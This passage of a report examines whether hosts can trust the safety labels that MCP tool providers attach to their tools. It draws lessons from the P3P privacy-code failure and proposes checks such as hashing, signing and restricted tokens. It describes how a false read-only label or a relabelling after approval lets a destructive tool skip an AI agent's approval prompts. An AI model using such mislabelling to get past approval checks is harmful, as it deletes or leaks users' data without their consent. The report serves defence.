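For the office assistant, the main weakness is that permissions apply to whole servers. The file server needs write access for move_to_trash, so its container would also allow delete_file. The manifest vocabulary separates writing from deleting, but the container controls files by making a folder either read-only or writable. The container controls mail even less precisely. It can restrict the mail server to the provider's address, but it can't distinguish fetching a message from deleting one, since both are traffic to that address.

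### When the provider hides the code

The company cannot read a remote server's code or put it in a container, but it can still study the descriptions of the server's tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a program that predicts from a tool's published information whether the tool could pass on planted instructions. On 97 tools, its predictions matched judgements based on the source code 69.8 percent of the time. Such predictions are useful for deciding which tools to examine first, but analysing a description cannot reveal an effect that the description leaves out.

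The company can also call the tool and check the result separately. For example, someone can call a remote remove_document on a test file, then open the provider's website to see whether the file is in the trash. This check works for effects on the company's own data, but it can't show whether the provider keeps a copy or passes the text to a partner. For the limit "nothing leaves the company", the only cautious label for a remote tool is therefore that it sends data out.

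Repeated calls can show whether a tool has changed since someone checked it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Their program later sends a secret selection of the same inputs and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools from published servers gave different answers, although their version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven changed after the same version was reinstalled. A company that rechecks labels only when a version number changes would have missed all seven.

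Comparing a tool's answers with reference answers doesn't reliably show whether its effect has changed. The answer can change while the effect stays the same, and a tool that returns "Done" after moving a file to the trash can also return "Done" after destroying it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the reference answers came from a tool that was already faulty, a tool with the same fault will also pass the comparison.

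### Checking 200 tools

Suppose a company has 200 tools, 40 of them destructive, and 10 percent of the destructive ones, or 4 tools, are wrongly labeled safe. The 10 percent is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one, given that labels of this kind left 5.4 percent of pairs unprotected in Yao and colleagues' calculation. If all 160 harmless tools are also labeled safe, the company has to find 4 wrong labels among 164.

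A checker examines all 164. Let r be its recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tools that it flags. Then:

```
wrong labels that survive = 4 · (1 − r)
false alarms              = 160 · f
share of alarms false     = 160f / (160f + 4r)
```

With r at 80 percent and f at 5 percent, the checker finds 3.2 of the 4 wrong labels on average and raises 8 false alarms. The table compares this with two other checkers. The first row uses the rates estimated above for DCIChecker across its full collection, though it could perform worse on annotations. The last column assumes that the checker's misses are independent.

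| Recall | False-alarm rate | Wrong labels that survive | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Chance that at least one wrong label survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.5% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 19% | 53% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 8 | 71% | 59% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.2 | 32 | 89% | 19% |

The checker whose alarms are wrong nearly nine times out of ten may still be the best of the three. At eight tools an hour, a person could review its 36 alarms in about four and a half hours, while reviewing all 164 tools would take more than 20. The checker in the middle row requires only about an hour and a half of review, but it leaves a 59 percent chance that a destructive tool keeps its safe label. Spending three more hours, once, to reduce that chance to 19 percent seems worthwhile.

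The balance changes if nobody reviews the alarms and the company requires approval for every flagged tool. If the agent calls each tool five times a day, 32 false alarms become 160 needless approval requests a day. A sensitive checker therefore makes sense only if someone reviews its alarms.

A second method helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If a sandbox test caught 80 percent of what a code check with 80 percent recall had missed, only 0.16 wrong labels would remain on average. In practice, the two methods miss some of the same problems. For example, code that deletes data only after a year may be in a library that the code check doesn't read, and the sandbox test would end before it ran. For a limit such as "never delete anything for good", the company should also keep backups that the agent's tools can't reach.

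The result holds only for the day of the check, so each label that marks a tool as safe should include the date and the version checked. When the tool's version or definition changes, the gateway can treat the tool as unlabelled until someone checks it again. Running the test calls every month can also catch some changes made without a new version number.

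## When the tool provider writes the labels

A false label can be deliberate, because the tool provider writes the MCP annotations and gains when users see fewer warnings. In Claude, for instance, a read-only label can let a tool run without prompts. Read-only tools can also run faster, since Codex CLI runs them in parallel and Claude Code starts them at roughly double the rate, according to *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Anthropic's directory ranks connectors by usage (Anthropic, *Connectors directory*), so a tool that interrupts people less may also rank higher.

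Honest providers want the same rewards. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, Taylor describes a server whose tools only fetched data. ChatGPT displayed them all as "write" tools until he added the missing hints. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complain that ChatGPT asked for approval of every harmless query despite the accurate read-only label. Another thread, *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, describes the same prompts for a company's internal tools as too disruptive to work with.

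Vaughan hopes that the extra speed will persuade more providers to add labels. It probably will, but a false label brings the same speed as a true one. If tidy_folder is labeled read-only but deletes old drafts, a host may run it twice at the same time on the same folder without asking about either call.

### What use is a label that nobody can trust?

MCP's designers discussed this problem when they reviewed the original proposal for annotations. Co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought annotations would be very useful if hosts could trust them, but wondered what a host could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, which is only a display name. According to Model Context Protocol, the outcome was a compromise. The specification calls every annotation a hint, requires hosts to treat hints as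 untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves it up to each host how much weight to give them.

Hosmer's rule is easy to apply, and it has almost no downside in a host that follows MCP's cautious defaults, because that host already treats unlabelled tools as destructive. But hosts vary in how strictly they follow those defaults. A host that runs any tool that lacks a warning would lose the few warnings it gets if it ignored labels from unknown providers.

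Hosmer has a better case about titles than the maintainers allow. If the host shows a tool's title in an approval prompt, a user may approve "Preview folder" without realising that the tool empties the folder. The maintainers overlook this risk when they consider titles harmless on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name.

The compromise depends on the word "trusted", which each host interprets for itself. Most hosts treat every installed server as trusted. This is a weak test, because a user who installs a file server has decided that the assistant needs files, not that the server's labels are accurate. In a draft document on MCP security, Mohiuddin writes that hosts trust servers to scope their own tools' effects correctly, and warns that this assumption often fails.

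### Believing warnings but not reassurances

A host can act on warning labels from any provider but require better evidence for reassuring ones, which partly answers Spahr-Summers. A provider that labels its remove_document tool "destructive" makes users confirm its use more often, so it has little reason to apply the label falsely. A false warning wastes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas a false "read-only" label could lead to the loss of the file. MCP's defaults are the same as the warning values.

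For deletions, the rule could be:

```
skip the prompt = the company has marked the tool safe
                  AND the provider gives no warning
```

| Provider's label | Company's label | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | None | Asks |
| Read-only | None | Asks, as if the tool had no label |
| Destructive | Safe | Asks, and reports the disagreement to whoever maintains the labels |
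| Read-only | Safe | Runs the call |

The disagreement in the third row is valuable because it can show that a tool has changed. Suppose an honest provider changes tidy_folder so that it deletes drafts, and changes destructiveHint from false to true. The company's own label still marks the tool as safe. Under Hosmer's rule, the host would ignore the new warning and delete the drafts without asking.

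Some disagreements are only about definitions. A move to the trash is destructive under MCP's definition but not under the company's, so someone has to record an exception for move_to_trash, or the host will prompt for approval every time. A provider could also abuse warnings by marking everything destructive until users approve them without reading, though this would annoy its own customers.

### The privacy codes that websites wrote about themselves

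Web browsers once relied on labels of this kind. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a standard for describing a website's privacy practices in a form browsers could read. Its supporters thought it unrealistic to expect people to read a long policy at every site, which by one estimate would take 244 hours a year. The World Wide Web Consortium published the standard in 2002 after five years of work (Cranor, 2013, *Necessary But Not Sufficient*).

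A site could summarise its practices in a *compact policy*, a string of short codes about its cookies. Cookies are small pieces of data that sites store in a browser, often to recognise the visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site the person is visiting, such as an advertising network. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, explain how Internet Explorer used the codes at its default setting, which most people never changed:

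1. It rejected any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy.
2. It looked for combinations of codes on a list of unsatisfactory practices, such as collecting identifying information without offering a choice. If it found one, it rejected a third-party cookie and kept a first-party cookie only for the current session.
3. It accepted all other cookies.

The first step gave advertisers a strong reason to publish a policy, and the last made it easy to publish a meaningless one. The browser never checked whether the codes existed or whether required ones were missing. It blocked only what it could recognise as bad, as did the Cedar rule that failed to stop remove_file.

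In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Internet Explorer would have accepted all the policies in this table.

| Compact policy | Source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 sites, many of which probably copied it from Microsoft's support pages | No codes for the kind of data or how long the site keeps it |
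| `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM` | 4,360 sites, with the same codes as a post on an O'Reilly blog | Passed the automated checks, but sites used it without regard to their own practices |
| `AMZN` | Amazon | An invented code |
| `DSP LAW` | Facebook | Covers only how to resolve disputes |

Of the 33,139 policies, the browser would have treated only 381 as unsatisfactory, and it would have accepted about 98 percent of the faulty ones. A third-party site with practices on the browser's list gained nothing by admitting them, because the browser would reject its cookies whether it published an honest policy or none. Such sites had good reason to publish no policy or a false one, so these figures don't mean that nearly every site was lying.

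The error rate is a lower bound, since the program looked only for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. Leon and colleagues also examined 41 sites by hand and could compare the codes with a written privacy policy at 19 of them. All 19 had discrepancies, and 15 had major ones. The researchers had chosen the sites for their copied or faulty codes, so the sample wasn't typical. But Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2008), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, had already found that most full P3P policies, which are longer than the codes, differed from the sites' written privacy policies.

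Some errors were slips, where administrators swapped letters within a code or probably used one they remembered from an early draft. Leon and colleagues think most errors came from people who wanted to get their cookies past the filter and didn't consider whether the codes were accurate. Microsoft itself recommended `CAO PSA OUR` as a fix for a technical problem with pages inside frames. According to the O'Reilly post, its codes would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". A popular question-and-answer site also had an example, but with a warning that the codes had to match what the reader's site did. None of the 33,139 sites had copied that example.

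In 2009, Facebook's compact policy was the single invented code `HONK`. After the study appeared, Facebook replaced `DSP LAW` with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, and the browser still accepted its cookies. Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012) reports that Microsoft accused Google in February 2012 of also using P3P to bypass the browser's privacy settings. In a reply that Barnes (2012) forwarded to a web standards mailing list, Google called it "impractical" for a modern website to comply with Microsoft's request. The reply was self-serving, but P3P's vocabulary did have limits. Amazon complained about the "binary limitations" of the full P3P format, and MCP's four true-or-false hints can express far less.

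Outside supervision didn't help. TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34 percent) had errors, the same rate as for all sites. TRUSTe said it didn't routinely check P3P. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but as of June 2012 none had taken public action over a false one. Cranor concluded that P3P had become "a useless standard" without enforcement.

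### How far the comparison holds for agents

A host that skips prompts for tools labelled read-only gives providers a reason to use that label, just as Internet Explorer gave websites a reason to post favourable P3P policies. Inaccurate labels are harder to detect in MCP. Leon and colleagues could find many bad P3P policies by their form alone, because P3P had dozens of codes that could be missing or contradict each other. MCP's readOnlyHint is either true or false, and both values are valid, so an inaccurate label looks exactly like an accurate one. Leon and colleagues expected that sites would have corrected their errors if the browser had checked for them, but that less detectable errors might have increased. Nearly all errors in MCP's annotations are of the less detectable kind.

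Other differences favour the office. P3P described what a company did with data on its own computers, where visitors couldn't look, but the office can test what remove_document does to the office's files. For "nothing leaves the company", though, the office is in the same position as those visitors, because it can't observe what a remote provider does with the text it receives. The office may also have only a dozen servers to examine, whereas a person browsing the web meets hundreds of advertisers without choosing them.

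Tool providers may also have less reason to lie. A rejected cookie could stop parts of a website from working, while a destructive label in Claude only leads to a question. Customers also notice missing files sooner than they notice tracking. It is still unknown whether MCP providers mislabel tools on the scale that websites mislabeled their privacy practices under P3P.

### Review by a directory

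The mildest remedy is to require providers to justify their labels. OpenAI, for example, requires a justification of three hints with every plugin. A written reason doesn't prove that a hint is accurate, but a reviewer can compare it with the tool. OpenAI also accepts submissions only from verified people or organisations and may remove plugins for misrepresentation, which gives providers an incentive to be honest.

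Reviewers do catch mismatches. They told Hyunje_kim, when rejecting the submission, that at least one tool's annotations didn't appear to match its behaviour. A reply in the same thread, apparently from OpenAI, said the company wanted to turn most such rejections into automatic checks on the submission form. A form can detect a missing hint but not whether a "read-only" label is true.

The published figures on rejections don't measure how often providers submit false labels. OpenAI's current guidelines call incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection" but give no number. An undated support page from Anthropic, which describes an older submission process, attributes 30 percent of rejections to missing annotations, a figure that doesn't include incorrect ones.

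Anthropic's directory requires a title and either readOnlyHint or destructiveHint for every tool. Under the policy of Anthropic, descriptions must also "precisely match actual functionality", and reviews continue after a connector is listed. The connectors come in two tiers:

- *Community.* Anthropic scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it in this tier without reviewing it in depth.
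- *Verified.* Anthropic may select connectors that are especially useful for a closer review, in which people run a functional test of each tool.

A functional test can catch a tool that is labeled "read-only" but visibly changes something. But Anthropic warns that verification isn't a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. A badge, like TRUSTe's seals, covers only what the reviewer checked.

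The tiers also don't seem to affect how much Claude relies on the annotations. According to Anthropic, a connector's tools run the same way in both tiers, so Claude can apparently skip a prompt based on a read-only label whether or not anyone has tested it. Anthropic is stricter about links. A provider can list web addresses that Claude may open without asking, but Anthropic removes any address that the provider doesn't own. Claude could similarly skip prompts only for tools that have passed the functional test.

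A directory can also exclude a kind of action. Anthropic's policy bars software that executes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic agrees in writing. A server with a place_order tool would probably not be listed, whatever its labels.

### Relabelling by the host's owner

A company can write its own labels and use the provider's only as warnings. In Claude, users can at least choose which of a connector's tools the agent may use. makandra's *Claude*, a guide to setting up read-only access, recommends this, but notes that the settings apply to Claude.ai and Claude Desktop and not to Claude Code in the terminal.

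The company's label is better evidence than the provider's because the company has no reason to hide a deletion from itself. It can still be wrong, though. If someone at the company labels a tool harmless because its description says "Removes old items from view", the label still relies on the provider's words. The company therefore needs to check the code or try the tool in a sandbox before using the label to skip a confirmation prompt.

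### Fixing and signing the definition

A provider can also change a label after the company has approved it. To detect this, the gateway can store a hash of each approved tool definition. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash.

```
approved = hash(name, description, inputSchema, annotations)
```

The gateway recomputes the hashes whenever the server sends its list of tools. If a tool's hash has changed, the gateway blocks that tool until someone reviews and approves the new definition.

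A hash used to detect changes to a tool has to cover the tool's annotations. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a gateway that holds new tools for review and uses a hash to detect later changes. As of March 2026, the hash left out the annotations, though the developers planned to fix this. They gave the example of a tool that changes from read-only to destructive without triggering a new review. The opposite change is more dangerous, because a provider could get remove_document approved with a destructive label and later relabel it read-only, and a host that relied on the annotation would stop asking for confirmation.

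A matching hash proves only that the definition is the one somebody approved. The definition may have been inaccurate when it was approved, and the code behind it may have changed since. If the company runs the server on its own machines, it can also pin the software version. A remote provider can replace the code at any time and keep sending the same definition.

A provider can digitally sign a tool's definition with a secret key, and the host can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text and that nobody altered it on the way, for instance in a compromised gateway. It doesn't prove that the labels are true, because a provider can sign false ones just as easily. Proof of domain ownership, which the open MCP Registry requires and Anthropic's directory doesn't, has the same limitation, because it establishes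 who the provider is but not whether the provider is honest.

Signatures become more useful when someone other than the provider signs. The company's security team could test remove_document and sign its definition, and the gateway could refuse every tool without the team's signature. The signature would prove that the team approved the definition, but that approval is only as reliable as the team's test.

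### Limits that need no label

Cranor distinguishes privacy by policy, which relies on companies to do what they say, from privacy by architecture, which makes misuse technically difficult. The remedies discussed so far all try to make the provider's statement more believable. The alternative is to limit the agent's access so that it can't take the harmful action even if the label is false.

The Agentic AI Foundation recommends giving a server's access token only the rights its tools need, separating writing from reading, and enforcing these limits somewhere the company controls. In its example, GitHub's setup for agents that work on software projects, the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a gateway determines which tools the agent can see.

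For the office assistant, such measures could look like this:

| Limit | Measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "never delete anything for good" | A file token without the right to delete permanently, and a database account that can only read | If the token allows editing, a tool can overwrite a file with a blank page |
| "ask me before you spend more than 50 dollars" | A payment card that declines larger purchases | The card refuses without asking, and a supplier may accept an order by email and send an invoice |
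| "nothing leaves the company" | A firewall that lets local servers reach only listed addresses, and a mail system that holds messages to outsiders | A service on the list can pass the data on |

These measures are strongest when someone other than the tool provider enforces them. Suppose the company keeps files with a large storage service and uses an unknown developer's MCP server to work on them. If the server's token permits only reading, the storage service refuses a deletion however the developer labels the tool. But if the storage service also wrote the MCP server, the company relies on one provider for both the label and the restriction. The restriction is still better evidence than the label, because it applies to every program that uses the token, and other customers would notice if it failed.

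They also require more work than labels, and some services don't offer narrow enough permissions. A token that allows moving files to the trash may also allow emptying it. In that case the company has to rely instead on backups and a gateway rule, with a label it has checked itself.

### What each provider's labels may decide

Model Context Protocol contrasts a company's internal servers, whose annotations the company can base its policy on, with a random server from the internet, whose annotations are "informational at best". Most providers fall between the two. Warnings apply no matter who writes them, so this table covers only labels that mark a tool as safe.

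| Provider | What its "safe" labels may decide | What they may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own developers | Whether to skip prompts and retry failed calls | Exceptions to a "never" limit, until someone else has tested the tool |
| An outside provider whose tools the company has tested and whose definitions it has fixed | Whether to skip prompts, until the definition or version changes | Exceptions to a "never" limit, which need the company's own label and, where possible, a restricted token |
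| A verified connector that the company hasn't tested | Whether to skip prompts for reading data that isn't confidential | Whether to skip prompts for any tool that changes data or sends it out |
| A community connector, or open-source software that nobody at the company has checked | Which tools the company examines first | Whether a call may run, which waits for the company's own label |
| An unknown provider with a remote server | Nothing | Access to confidential data or live accounts, which the company should withhold |
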